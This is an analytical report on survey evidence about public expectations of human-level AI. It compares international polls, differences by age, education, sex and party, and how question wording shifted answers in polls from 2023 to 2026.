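The large international surveys of 2023 could have shown whether other countries shared the American and British expectations. Two of them date from early and late in the year. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, gave the first findings from a survey of ten European countries and the United States by the Centre for the Governance of AI and its partners. In October, the pollster Deltapoll interviewed people in nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, which published the findings as *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* just before Britain's AI Safety Summit.

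The University of Toronto's survey covered the most varied set of countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Chile and Japan. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* outlines the survey's methods and main results.

| Survey | Fieldwork in 2023 | Countries | Respondents | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues | January–February | 11 | 13,350 | 91% agree that AI needs careful management |
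| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 9–13 October | 9 | 10,163 | In every country, most people want experts to test powerful AI |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute | October–November | 21 | Nearly 24,000 | 50% support developing AI |

The headline findings from these surveys don't include when people expected human-level AI, or even what share of people expected it. The closest proxies are answers to other questions that might correlate with those expectations.

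Deltapoll found that in nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI. This suggests people can imagine very capable AI, but they could be thinking of 2030 or 2130. They could also be thinking of fairly simple systems in charge of something important, such as weapons or a power grid.

The Toronto researchers asked whether AI had or would have certain capabilities, according to Dreksler, Law and colleagues. This is closer to asking about human-level AI, but people can think that AI has particular abilities without thinking that it matches humans in general. In Public First's poll, for instance, 66% of Britons thought that AI could play chess at a human level, about three times the share who thought that human-level AI existed.

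Dreksler, Law and colleagues report that 65% of people in Britain and 63% in the United States told Ipsos's repeated global survey in 2023 that AI products and services made them nervous, up 16 and 11 percentage points respectively since December 2021. ChatGPT's first months coincided with this large change in how people felt about AI, but answers to the most closely matched American questions about whether computers or AI would surpass people barely changed. People can become more nervous about a technology because they have started to encounter it at work, without changing their minds about how capable it will become.

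Expectations about job loss are another common proxy for expectations about human-level AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues conclude from several surveys that most people in North America and Europe don't expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years. This doesn't show that they think human-level AI is far off, since many Americans who thought it had already arrived presumably still had jobs.

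The eleven-country survey may yet provide more direct evidence. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues planned to report what people predicted the effects of AI would be over the coming decades, but their preliminary findings cover only the statement about careful management. Their American sample also included 775 people who had taken part in the 2018 survey. If the researchers repeated that survey's question about high-level machine intelligence, comparing the two sets of answers could show how many of these people changed their forecasts.

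### How little there is from elsewhere

Pollsters had many opportunities to ask about human-level AI. In October and November 2023 alone, Deltapoll and the Toronto researchers interviewed about 34,000 people between them, and Ipsos (2024) interviewed roughly 17,000 more in 17 countries for Google. The subject was evidently not a priority for the organizations paying for most of this work. A government preparing for a safety summit has more immediate use for public opinion on testing than for guesses about when human-level AI will arrive.

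A third of residents of the United Arab Emirates believed that robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, according to *How comfortable are you working with a robot?*, an undated radio report on YouGov research. About one in six thought that robots had developed enough emotional capability for friendship. In YouGov's early British poll, the corresponding figures were 21% for intelligence and 6% for emotional capacities advanced enough to form relationships.

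In Germany, the MeMo:KI project surveyed about a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Dreksler, Law and colleagues call it perhaps the most exhaustive and long-running tracker of opinion on AI. Respondents said, among other things, which tasks they thought AI could do at all. Their answers describe views of current AI rather than forecasts, but the monthly interviews make the project one of the few sources outside the English-speaking world that could show how opinion changed around ChatGPT's release.

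AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022), last updated in January 2024, has one entry under Asian surveys, a Japanese poll by Kyodo News about regulating AI chatbots. The same author's separate list of American surveys had 45 entries. Dreksler, Law and colleagues give examples of polls that compared AI's intelligence with people's or asked when AI would reach some level, and almost all of them are American or British.

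Some of this gap may be due to incomplete searches rather than a lack of polls. AI Impacts notes that its list isn't exhaustive, and the database behind the review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues contains only survey questions in English. A Korean or Brazilian newspaper could have commissioned a good poll on human-level AI that neither would have found. But the big international surveys are easy to find, and their summaries give no figures comparable to the American and British ones.

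### Why countries are hard to compare

Even if the Emirati and British figures are both accurate for the people who answered, it doesn't follow that people in the Emirates had a higher opinion of robots than Britons did.

Age may explain part of the difference, since the Emirates have a young population and younger people in both countries were more likely to answer "already". It can't explain all of it, because 31% of residents of the Emirates in their thirties gave that answer, compared with 26% of Britons aged 18 to 24. It is harder to tell whom the Emirati sample represents, because close to nine in ten residents are foreign nationals.

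#### Translation

The Toronto researchers worked in 12 languages. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues used professional translation firms and had other people check the translations. Such checks catch mistakes, but some differences remain even in a perfect translation.

Public First asked about AI "as smart as a human". The natural French word for both "smart" and "intelligent" is *intelligent*, so a translation would lose any difference English speakers hear between them. "Robot" is even harder to translate. The ordinary Chinese term for a chatbot, *liaotian jiqiren*, literally means "chat robot", so a Chinese version of YouGov's tracker would seem to include ChatGPT much more clearly than the English one does, and might get more "already" answers for that reason alone.

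#### Who is online

Online samples are a bigger problem in countries where many people don't use the internet. Leaving out the roughly 7% of American adults who are offline can shift a result by at most 7 points. Where half of adults are offline, an online result of 60% means the figure for the whole population could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

People who are online in poorer countries also tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. In a 2022 survey that Dreksler, Law and colleagues cite, more than 90% of respondents in India had heard of AI, compared with 75% in the United States. But roughly half of India's population was not yet online, and awareness was probably much lower among them, so Indians as a whole may not have been better informed than Americans.

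The Toronto survey shows a similar pattern. On average across its 21 countries, 40% of respondents had used ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center, which recruits by random sampling, found that 18% of American adults had used it in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024. A good part of the difference probably comes from who takes online surveys, since the Toronto average is higher even though it includes China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. Americans may also have been slower to take it up than people elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a widely read annual review of AI, uses the Toronto data for global perceptions of ChatGPT, so these sampling problems can easily affect general claims about world opinion.

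Differences in weighting can also create apparent differences between countries. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues weighted their American answers by age, gender, race, education, region and past vote, but weighted answers within each European country by age and gender only. Suppose a quarter of a country's adults have degrees but half of the sample does, and that 40% of graduates and 20% of everyone else expect human-level AI soon. Without weighting by education, the sample would show 30% expecting it soon, when the true figure is 25%. If pollsters weighted by education in one country but not in another, they could find a 5-point difference between two populations with identical opinions.

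#### Small national samples

Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues surveyed 13,350 people, but the precision of each country's results depends on its own sample size. The margin of error is under 2 points for the United Kingdom, with 3,144 respondents, and nearly 5 for Sweden, with only 438. A difference between Sweden and the Netherlands, which had 452 respondents, would have to exceed 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

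Rankings make this worse because they lead readers to compare every country with every other. Nine countries make 36 pairs, and about two of those would differ by more than a 95% margin by chance alone.

#### Habits in using answer scales

People in different countries also use the same answer options differently. Survey researchers have often found that respondents in Japan, for example, prefer the middle of a scale, while those in much of Latin America choose the ends more readily. People in some places are also more likely to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues point out that their statement about careful management "invites consent" anyway, which is a reason to interpret the 91% agreement with caution.

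In Deltapoll's survey, Japan had the lowest agreement on both independent testing of powerful AI (59%) and a government-backed safety institute (51%). This could reflect a real difference of opinion or a preference for noncommittal answers. If Japanese respondents are generally reluctant to agree, that reluctance doesn't outweigh everything else, because Germany had the lowest agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

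On the statement about extinction, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. At least 47% of Germans and 31% of South Koreans therefore neither agreed nor disagreed. More Germans than South Koreans took no side, so the lower agreement in Germany doesn't necessarily mean more opposition.

Asking for a year avoids some of these difficulties, because the question has no middle option and no statement to agree with, and a year means the same thing in every language. People in different countries could still differ in how willing they are to guess. If 15% chose "don't know" in one country and 45% in another, the two medians would describe very different parts of the population, so pollsters would need to publish the "don't know" shares alongside the medians.

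## Differences by age, education, sex and party

Comparing groups within one country avoids translation problems, but the groups can still differ in how many people give an estimate. Public First asked Americans in March 2023 when AI would be as smart as a human, and 25% of people aged 65 and over said they didn't know, compared with 5% of those aged 18 to 24.

Among people who gave an answer, older Americans expected human-level AI somewhat later than younger ones. The gap looks much larger when people who gave no answer are included. Men and women, and graduates and non-graduates, differed mainly in how many thought human-level AI had already arrived. Party made almost no difference.

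The margins of error below for Public First's groups assume a simple random sample. The true margins are somewhat wider, and there are many comparisons, so a difference that only just exceeds its margin is weak evidence.

### Age

| Age | Respondents | Already | By the end of 2039 | 2040 or later | Never | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 290 | 27% | 62% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 25–34 | 285 | 26% | 53% | 30% | 4% | 12% |
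| 35–44 | 288 | 30% | 65% | 19% | 5% | 12% |
| 45–54 | 309 | 30% | 60% | 7% | 9% | 23% |
| 55–64 | 347 | 30% | 55% | 14% | 10% | 21% |
| 65 and over | 533 | 26% | 46% | 13% | 16% | 25% |

(The "by the end of 2039" column includes the "already" answers. Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more or less than 100%.)

In the youngest group, 62% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 46% in the oldest. This 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

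Dividing each share by the proportion of the group that gave an answer excludes the "don't know" responses. For people aged 65 and over, this gives 46% ÷ 0.75 = 61%. The last column below also excludes the "never" responses.

| Age | Everyone | Without "don't know" | Without "don't know" or "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 62% | 65% | 69% |
| 25–34 | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 35–44 | 65% | 74% | 78% |
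| 45–54 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 55–64 | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| 65 and over | 46% | 61% | 78% |

Without the "don't know" answers, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrinks from 16 points to 4, which is well within the margin of error. The 45–54 group now stands out at 78%, 13 points above the youngest adults and 17 above the oldest. Both differences are well beyond chance. It isn't obvious why people of that age expect human-level AI soonest.

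This calculation assumes that people who answered "don't know" would have split in the same way as everyone else their age, which may not be true. The true figure for people aged 65 and over could be anywhere from 46%, if all the undecided doubted that AI would match humans before 2040, to 71%, if none of them did.

Older people were also more likely to rule human-level AI out, with 16% of the oldest group answering "never" compared with 5% of the youngest. Excluding "don't know" answers widens the gap to 21% against 5%. Young people who didn't expect human-level AI soon mostly chose a later date rather than "never". Among those aged 18 to 24, 30% picked 2040 or later, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over.

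Most of the older people who answered "never" probably meant it literally, rather than "not in my lifetime". Public First's next question was about which abilities an AI would need to match human intelligence. It didn't mention dates, and 18% of people aged 65 and over chose the option that an AI can never be as smart as a human, compared with 6% of those aged 18 to 24.

Among people who thought human-level AI was possible and gave a date, older Americans expected it sooner than younger ones. In the oldest group, 78% expected it by the end of 2039, compared with 69% of the youngest (last column of the table). Sentience Institute's medians exclude "never" answers, so breaking them down by age could make older people look less skeptical than younger ones.

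The difference over "never" fits Rethink Priorities' April 2023 finding that older adults were more skeptical "by a substantial margin" that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people. That question had no time limit and left very few people undecided. If older people who would have said "don't know" elsewhere had to choose a side, many may have chosen the skeptical one. Leaving out the undecided would then understate how skeptical older people were.

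By March 2025, the age gap was hard to find. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which repeated the question about AI eventually becoming more intelligent than people, has these results:

| Age | Respondents | Already or likely | Unlikely | Not sure | Already or likely, without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 280 | 60% | 26% | 14% | 70% |
| 30–44 | 204 | 65% | 22% | 12% | 74% |
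| 45–64 | 378 | 58% | 22% | 19% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 269 | 56% | 22% | 21% | 71% |

Older people were again less sure, but no more likely to think that AI wouldn't overtake people. They may have become less skeptical after two more years of AI news. Rethink Priorities' older respondents may also have been unusual, since they came from a research site that probably attracts fewer older people. YouGov's groups are also small, with margins of error of 7 to 9 points each after allowing for weighting. The margin for the difference between the youngest and oldest is about 11 points, so a moderate age gap could easily be missing from this table by chance.

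Older Americans seem to have expected AI to be important, but they were much less positive about it than younger Americans. When YouGov asked in June 2023 whether people in 100 years would see the internet, the smartphone or AI as the most revolutionary, 52% of those aged 65 and over chose AI, compared with 38% of those under 30. Only 19% of the older group thought AI's effects on society were positive, compared with 45% of the younger group.

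Familiarity explains only part of the difference in "don't know" answers. In April 2023, 49% of Americans aged 65 and over told Morning Consult that they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about AGI, compared with 33% of those aged 18 to 34. But the share who had heard nothing at all was 18% in both groups. Only 5% of Public First's youngest respondents answered "don't know", so some of them were probably guessing despite knowing little about the subject. Older people who knew as little seem to have been more willing to say so.

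### Education

In Public First's poll, 23% of the 754 graduates thought human-level AI already existed, compared with 30% of the 1,298 people without a degree. The margin of error on this difference is about 4 points. Graduates were also less likely to answer "don't know" (14% compared with 19%).

Similar shares of graduates (54%) and non-graduates (57%) expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. Excluding "don't know" answers widens the gap to 63% against 70%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Graduates were more willing to answer, and many of the extra answers were distant dates, with 24% of graduates choosing 2040 or later, compared with 15% of non-graduates.

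Among people who gave an answer, the median was in 2030–2039 for graduates and in 2023–2029 for non-graduates. The national median was in 2023–2029, but only by about one percentage point, so a sample with noticeably more graduates could have moved it into the 2030s.

Public First's polling does not support the explanation that graduates demand more of an AI before calling it as smart as a human, though the measure is crude. The pollster asked what such an AI would have to do and listed six abilities, including holding a conversation, feeling emotions and discovering a new scientific idea. Graduates ticked more of them on average, but only because fewer graduates answered "don't know". Among people who ticked at least one, graduates and non-graduates both chose about three.

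Graduates were less likely than non-graduates to say that AI as smart as a human already existed. But when the same poll asked which animal came closest to the most advanced AI in intelligence, 33% of graduates chose a human adult, compared with 27% of non-graduates. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that people without degrees were more impressed by AI.

The gap between Black and white respondents was larger than any by age, education, sex or party. Forty percent of the 266 Black respondents answered "already", compared with 27% of the 1,494 white respondents and 24% of the 134 Hispanic respondents. In the United States, Black and Hispanic adults are both less likely than white adults to have degrees, so differences by race could either widen or narrow the education gap. Separating the effects of race and education would require the individual answers.

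Other surveys offer only loose comparisons. In GovAI's 2018 survey, people with computer science or engineering degrees were a little more doubtful than the rest, but their forecasts overlapped considerably with the public's. YouGov's March 2025 tables divide people by income instead of education. In those tables, 16% of people with family incomes under $50,000 answered "already", compared with 12% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. This difference is in the same direction as Public First's result, but it is well within the margin of error.

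YouGov's robot tracker is better suited to checking the pattern because it has run for years. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2025), which reproduces the tracker's data, divides American adults into six levels of education, from no high school to postgraduate study. A group containing a tenth of adults would have a margin of error of up to 10 points in a single wave but only about 3 with ten waves pooled, which is small enough to detect a 7-point difference like the one in Public First's poll. However, the tracker asks about "most robots", so even a clear result might not apply to AI.

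### Sex

In Public First's poll, women were more likely than men to answer "already" (32% vs. 24%) and "don't know" (21% vs. 13%). The margin of error on each difference is 3 to 4 points. Men were more likely to choose a date between the poll and the end of 2039 (34% vs. 22%).

These differences nearly cancel in the totals. By the end of the 2030s, 58% of the 970 men and 54% of the 1,079 women expected human-level AI. Without the "don't know" answers, the figures are 67% and 68%. But they don't cancel in the medians, where women come out ahead of men, behind them or level with them depending on the method:

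| Who counts | Men's median | Women's median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2030–2039 | 2030–2039 |
| Everyone except "don't know" | 2030–2039 | 2023–2029 |
| Everyone except "don't know" and "already" | 2030–2039 | 2040–2049 |
| Only people who chose a future date | 2030–2039 | 2030–2039 |

(The first row treats "don't know" as later than every date.)

Women were less likely than men to choose a date in the near future, and more likely to choose either "already" or "don't know". An analyst could therefore use the same answers to put women's median one period earlier than men's or one period later, and neither result would be a good summary.

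The larger "already" share among women probably does not mean that they rated AI more highly. On the question about animals, only 24% of women thought a human adult was the closest match to the most advanced AI, compared with 34% of men. On Public First's question about dates, 9% of women and 8% of men answered "never", but on the next question, 15% of women and 8% of men chose the option that an AI can never be as smart as a human. Some of the women who chose that option must have given an answer other than "never" to the question about dates. Many may have answered "don't know", but some could even have answered "already".

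Other polls also point to greater skepticism or uncertainty among women. Rethink Priorities found women more skeptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, 66% of 531 men and 55% of 600 women thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. About half of that gap comes from uncertainty, since 21% of women and 12% of men weren't sure. Excluding those respondents, the figures are 75% of men and 70% of women, a difference within the margin of error of about 8 points. Men were slightly more likely than women to answer "already", at 15% against 12%, so the difference Public First found on that answer didn't recur.

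Women had less contact with AI than men in 2023, which may be why fewer of them gave a date. Morning Consult found that half of women had heard little or nothing about AGI, compared with 30% of men. In the previous month, 78% of women and 55% of men hadn't used any AI application.

Women were more cautious than men about AI, despite their doubts that it would surpass people. Rethink Priorities found that women were more likely to favor a pause on some AI research, while men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose one. A person can want to slow AI down because of its effects on jobs or privacy without expecting it to ever match human intelligence.

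### Party

Republicans, independents and Democrats gave almost the same answers about timing in 2023, and there was still no clear division in 2025:

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public First, March 2023** | | | |
| Respondents | 632 | 517 | 787 |
| Already | 30% | 26% | 27% |
| By the end of 2039, "already" included | 57% | 55% | 57% |
| Never | 9% | 7% | 9% |
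| Don't know | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| **YouGov, March 2025** | | | |
| Respondents | 311 | 431 | 389 |
| Already or likely | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| Unlikely | 22% | 23% | 26% |
| Not sure | 17% | 20% | 12% |

In the 2023 poll, excluding "don't know" answers, 70% of Republicans and 67% of each of the other two party groups expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. The margin of error for comparing any two of the groups is 5 to 6 points. In the 2025 poll, the margin for comparing Republicans with Democrats is about 10 points, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

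Two results hint at a difference between the parties, but in opposite directions. In 2023, 15% of Republicans chose Public First's option that an AI can never be as smart as a human, compared with 10% of Democrats. In 2025, 32% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought AI "very likely" to become more intelligent than people, compared with 23% of Kamala Harris voters. Both gaps barely exceed their margins of error. Adding the "somewhat likely" and "already" answers brings the totals to 66% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters, which is consistent with no difference.

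Public First didn't weight its sample by party. After weighting for other characteristics, 42% of its respondents were Democrats and 29% were Republicans, compared with YouGov's targets of 33% and 28% in June 2023. This larger share of Democrats would have made the national result too early if Democrats had expected human-level AI much sooner than everyone else. Because the parties gave similar answers, matching YouGov's targets would change the share expecting it by the end of the 2030s by less than one percentage point.

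Familiarity with AGI differed by party, but there was no matching difference in the dates people expected it to arrive. According to Morning Consult, 25% of Democrats had heard "a lot" about AGI, compared with 13% of Republicans. Almost all of this gap was among men. 42% of Democratic men had heard a lot, compared with 19% of Republican men, while the figures for women were 9% and 7%.

The parties were further apart on regulation. In March 2025, 83% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had found Democrats more favorable to a federal regulator but no party difference on a pause.

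Democrats' and Republicans' general attitudes to AI changed over this period. In June 2023, 38% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's overall effects on society were positive. In March 2025, 32% of each party expected positive effects. YouGov reported that by July 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to have positive effects. For most of the well-known people on YouGov's list, Republicans were also more likely to say that AI was better at thinking than that person. The exceptions were Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk, whom Democrats were more likely to rate below AI. A party difference over AI's intelligence may therefore have emerged since 2025, but these comparisons also reflect opinions of the public figures.

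### British groups

Most of the British evidence on group differences comes from related questions. In Public First's March 2023 poll, reported by Dupont and colleagues, 46% of adults under 35 had used ChatGPT, compared with 32% of all adults. Younger people were also more likely to believe that within a decade AI could do their job better than they could. Older people were only slightly more likely to think AI was developing faster than they had expected.

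In YouGov's early British poll about robots, young adults were somewhat more likely than the public as a whole to answer "already", but in Public First's American poll, the share who answered "already" was almost the same at every age.

Dupont and colleagues report majority support for a new AI regulator in every group they examined, including supporters of different parties and both sides of the Brexit referendum. That doesn't show that British voters also agreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Opinion on regulation is a poor guide to opinion on timing, since American Republicans and Democrats differed over regulation but gave nearly identical dates.

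## How the wording of the question changed the answer

Pollsters rarely asked Americans about human-level AI in the same words. The table lists seven of their 2023 questions. The last comes from a poll of 2,203 adults that Morning Consult ran for the news site Axios on 10–13 August (Axios 2023).

| Poll | Question | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | When an AI is "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human" | Already happened, eight periods, never, don't know | 28% already, another 28% by the end of 2039, 9% never, 17% don't know |
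| YouGov, 3 April | How likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people" | Four degrees of likelihood, already, don't know | 6% already, 57% likely, 23% unlikely, 15% don't know |
| Morning Consult, 3–6 April | Whether existing AI tools are capable of "achieving artificial general intelligence" | Yes or no, each "definitely" or "probably" | 70% yes |
| Rethink Priorities, April | The same as YouGov's on 3 April | Already, five degrees of likelihood | 10% already, 56% at least moderately likely, 15% not at all likely |
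| YouGov, 19–23 April | "By when, if ever, would you expect computers to become more intelligent than people?" | Already, five periods, never, not sure | 27% already, 39% later, 15% never, 18% not sure |
| Sentience Institute, May–July | How many years from now "the first human-level AI will be created" | Any number of years, with codes for "already" and "never" | Median of 5 years (2 years for AGI) |
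| Morning Consult for Axios, August | Whether humans or AI are smarter | Humans, AI, equally smart, don't know or no opinion | 34% humans, 22% AI, 16% equally smart, 28% don't know or no opinion |

(Neither Axios nor AI Impacts prints the August question in full, so the table gives only its substance.)

Most pairs of rows in the table differ in several ways, including the sample and the month, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single word. Better evidence comes from questions that the same people answered, and from experiments that randomly assigned people to different wordings.

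### "Already", from 6% to 28%

In YouGov's poll of 3 April, 6% of Americans thought AI had already caught up with people or overtaken them. The share was 10% in Rethink Priorities' poll, 22% in the Axios poll and 28% in Public First's. With samples of 2,000 or more, chance can't explain a range that wide. The number of people without an opinion can't explain it either, since leaving them out gives 7%, 10%, 31% and 34%.

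Part of the difference comes from the standard each question used. Public First asked about AI "as smart as a human", so people who thought AI was only as smart as humans could answer "already". The other three shares count only people who thought AI was *more* intelligent. In the Axios poll, another 16% thought humans and AI were equally smart, so 38% thought AI was at least as smart as humans, which is the figure comparable to Public First's 28%.

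The Axios poll gave a higher share than YouGov's on AI surpassing people and Public First's on AI matching them. AI Impacts suggests that some respondents may have taken the Axios question to be about intelligence in the abstract rather than about current AI. Someone who thinks machine intelligence has no natural limit could choose "AI is smarter" without meaning that ChatGPT is. But an abstract reading could equally lead people to choose "humans are smarter" because humans build AI, so it wouldn't necessarily raise the 22%.

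Two later YouGov polls suggest a different explanation. In July 2026, YouGov asked Americans directly about current AI. The share who rated it above the average person was more than three times the share who had answered "already" to the "eventually" question a few months earlier. The gap between the Axios and YouGov polls in 2023 was similar.

The most likely reason is that "eventually" makes people think about the future. The 27% who answered "very likely" on 3 April 2023 could include people who believe that AI has more or less overtaken us and felt that this answer said so. A direct comparison of humans and AI doesn't give them such an answer, and neither does a list of dates.

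YouGov's own polls fit this explanation:

| Subject | Answers offered | Place of "already" in the published list | When | "Already" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Degrees of likelihood | Fifth | April 2023 | 6% |
| AI | Degrees of likelihood | First | March 2025 | 13% |
| AI | Degrees of likelihood | First | Spring 2026 | 10% |
| Computers | Degrees of likelihood | Fifth | April 2022 | 15% |
| Computers | Periods | First | April 2023 | 27% |
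| Computers | Periods | First | April 2024 | 30% |

In five American polls that offered degrees of likelihood as answers, 6% to 15% of respondents said AI had already reached or passed human level. In three that offered a list of time periods, 27% to 30% did. Rethink Priorities' 10% fits the first group and Public First's 28% fits the second. Public First asked about AI matching people and YouGov about computers surpassing them, but their questions with time periods gave almost the same figure.

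All three lists of periods begin with "already", which complicates this. YouGov's 2025 and 2026 results for AI suggest that moving "already" to the top adds at most a few points to the share who choose it, although two or three years of AI progress could also have raised that share.

Morning Consult's own results differed even more. In April it asked whether existing AI tools were capable of achieving "AI singularity", which it had defined as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence, and 61% said yes. In August, 22% thought AI was smarter than humans. It is unlikely that nearly two thirds of the people who said yes in April had changed their minds by August.

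The April question allowed for further development and had no "don't know" option. It also opened with a sentence about technology companies that believed they had seen the first signs of AGI in their own systems, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Only 16% answered "yes, definitely", which is much closer to the August result.

### AI, computers or robots

YouGov offered degrees of likelihood as answers and listed "already" fifth. In 2022, 15% chose "already" for computers, and in 2023, 6% chose it for AI. The share was probably higher for computers because they have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess.

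The effect of the word "robots" is harder to isolate because YouGov's robot tracker also uses a different verb. Its middle statement, as quoted by Our World in Data, is that robots "will be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". A person can agree with this without expecting that robots ever will, so the verb should increase agreement compared with YouGov's "become". The word "robots" may reduce agreement among people who picture a machine with arms. The two effects could cancel out, so it is risky to treat similar results from the two questions as a sign that the wording doesn't matter.

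In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), the August poll, robots were the most common first association with the word "AI", at 20%. But the poll split software into several answer options, and text generators, chatbots, virtual assistants and image generators together made up 37%. Most Americans therefore probably didn't take a question about "AI" to be about robots.

### Smart compared with whom, and at what?

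"As smart as a human" and "more intelligent than people" leave respondents to decide which people to compare AI with. YouGov's poll of July 2026 shows how much this can matter. The figures below are the share who thought AI was better at thinking minus the share who thought it was worse:

| AI compared with the average... | Better minus worse |
|---|---|
| Toddler | +45 |
| Elementary school student | +40 |
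| High school student | +27 |
| Human | +4 |
| Computer programmer | +2 |
| College professor | +1 |

Almost all of the variation came from whether the question mentioned a child or an adult. Replacing the average human with a professor changed the margin by only 3 points, so a poll that specified an expert might have produced much the same result as one that said "a human".

The answers also depended on how respondents felt about the people AI was compared with. AI led Republicans by 15 points and Democrats by 13, but the average human by only 4. Since most Americans identify with or lean toward one of the two parties, these margins are hard to reconcile as judgments of intelligence. YouGov points out that Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to rate AI above the other party than above their own.

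Answers also depended on which ability the question asked about. In YouGov's early British poll about robots, 20% thought robots would never overtake humans in intelligence, but 45% thought robots would never develop emotional capacities advanced enough for relationships with people. Someone who counts emotional understanding as part of being "smart" is therefore likely to give a later date for human-level AI than someone who doesn't.

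A task-based definition should remove some of this ambiguity. Of the questions in the first table, only Morning Consult's came with one, which defined AGI as the ability to perform any task that a human can. That question also had the highest level of agreement. However, the lack of a "don't know" option and the sentence about technology companies' claims could easily have raised agreement more than the demanding definition lowered it, so the result doesn't show that task-based definitions make people more optimistic.

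Surveys of experts suggest that stricter definitions do lead to later dates. GovAI cites a 2014 study by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which experts put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. The study defined this as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 for the same probability, but they were asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The two studies surveyed different experts several years apart, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

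Pollsters can also change the wording when they report the results. In its American summary, Public First reported that respondents expected "a human level artificial general intelligence (AGI)" between 2023 and 2029, although the question was about an AI "as smart as a human". The Sentience Institute's respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, so even if researchers see no difference between the two, the public's answer about one isn't a safe guide to its answer about the other.

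### Matching or surpassing people

In April, Morning Consult asked 2,203 people in consecutive questions whether existing AI tools could match human intelligence (AGI) and whether they could surpass it (the singularity). 70% thought the tools could match it and 61% thought they could surpass it, so at least 9% of respondents answered the two questions differently.

The wording made less difference among people who used AI regularly. Of those who had used an AI application at least once a week, 83% said yes to the question about AGI and 79% to the one about the singularity. Among those who hadn't used one in the past month, the figures were 66% and 54%. Regular users may have been impressed enough by AI to agree with both, and they may also have been more inclined to say yes in general.

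The 9-point gap could overstate the effect of the wording. When people see two similar questions in a row, they tend to assume that the pollster wants different answers. The results might have been closer if each question had gone to a separate sample. The Axios poll has a similar problem. Its "equally smart" option, which 16% chose, prompted respondents to distinguish equality from superiority, which they might not have done otherwise.

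### "Eventually", a date or a probability

Between 2022 and 2023, YouGov replaced "eventually" with "by when, if ever" in its question about computers becoming more intelligent than people. In 2022, 22% thought this was unlikely. In 2023, 15% answered "never" and another 9% chose 2100 or later, a total of 24%. Many people who would call the event unlikely may choose a distant date when they have to pick a period. The samples were different, so the match may also be a coincidence.

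Survey respondents who don't have a date in mind can take cues from the list of dates they are offered. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues demonstrated the general effect in the 1980s by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. Among respondents whose options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. Among those whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% reported watching more than that. People seem to have taken the middle of the list as normal and placed themselves relative to it.

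If respondents to Public First's poll were drawn to the middle of the list of dates, that should have made their answers later. The list had eight periods and ended after 2200, so the middle two were 2050–2059 and 2060–2069. Only 8% of Americans chose either. Most of those who gave an answer chose one from the top of the list, whether out of haste or because they sincerely expected human-level AI soon. Any pull toward the middle was too weak to produce late dates.

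Probability estimates may be sensitive to the answer options a poll offers. In March 2023, Public First asked how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. It offered six answers, and the median was 1%, the third lowest. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. AI Impacts cites these two results as evidence that such answers are very sensitive to framing. The polls also used different samples and ran in different months, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain a fifteenfold gap.

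This is a reason for caution about the 2018 forecast of high-level machine intelligence, because respondents to that survey probably also chose from a short list of probability ranges. If most of those ranges were high, people without a firm view could have given a high probability simply by choosing a range near the middle of the list.

### Offering "never" and "don't know"

In the Axios poll, 28% had no opinion on whether humans or AI were smarter. When the same respondents were asked whether there was a threshold in AI's evolution after which humans could not take back control, 65% said yes, though two thirds of those said only "probably". The four published answers to that question run from "yes, definitely" to "no, definitely not" and add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not decline to answer.

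Whether humans will lose control of AI is surely no easier to judge than whether AI is smarter than humans today. Many of the people with no opinion on whether AI is smarter must have answered the question about control because the pollster required an answer.

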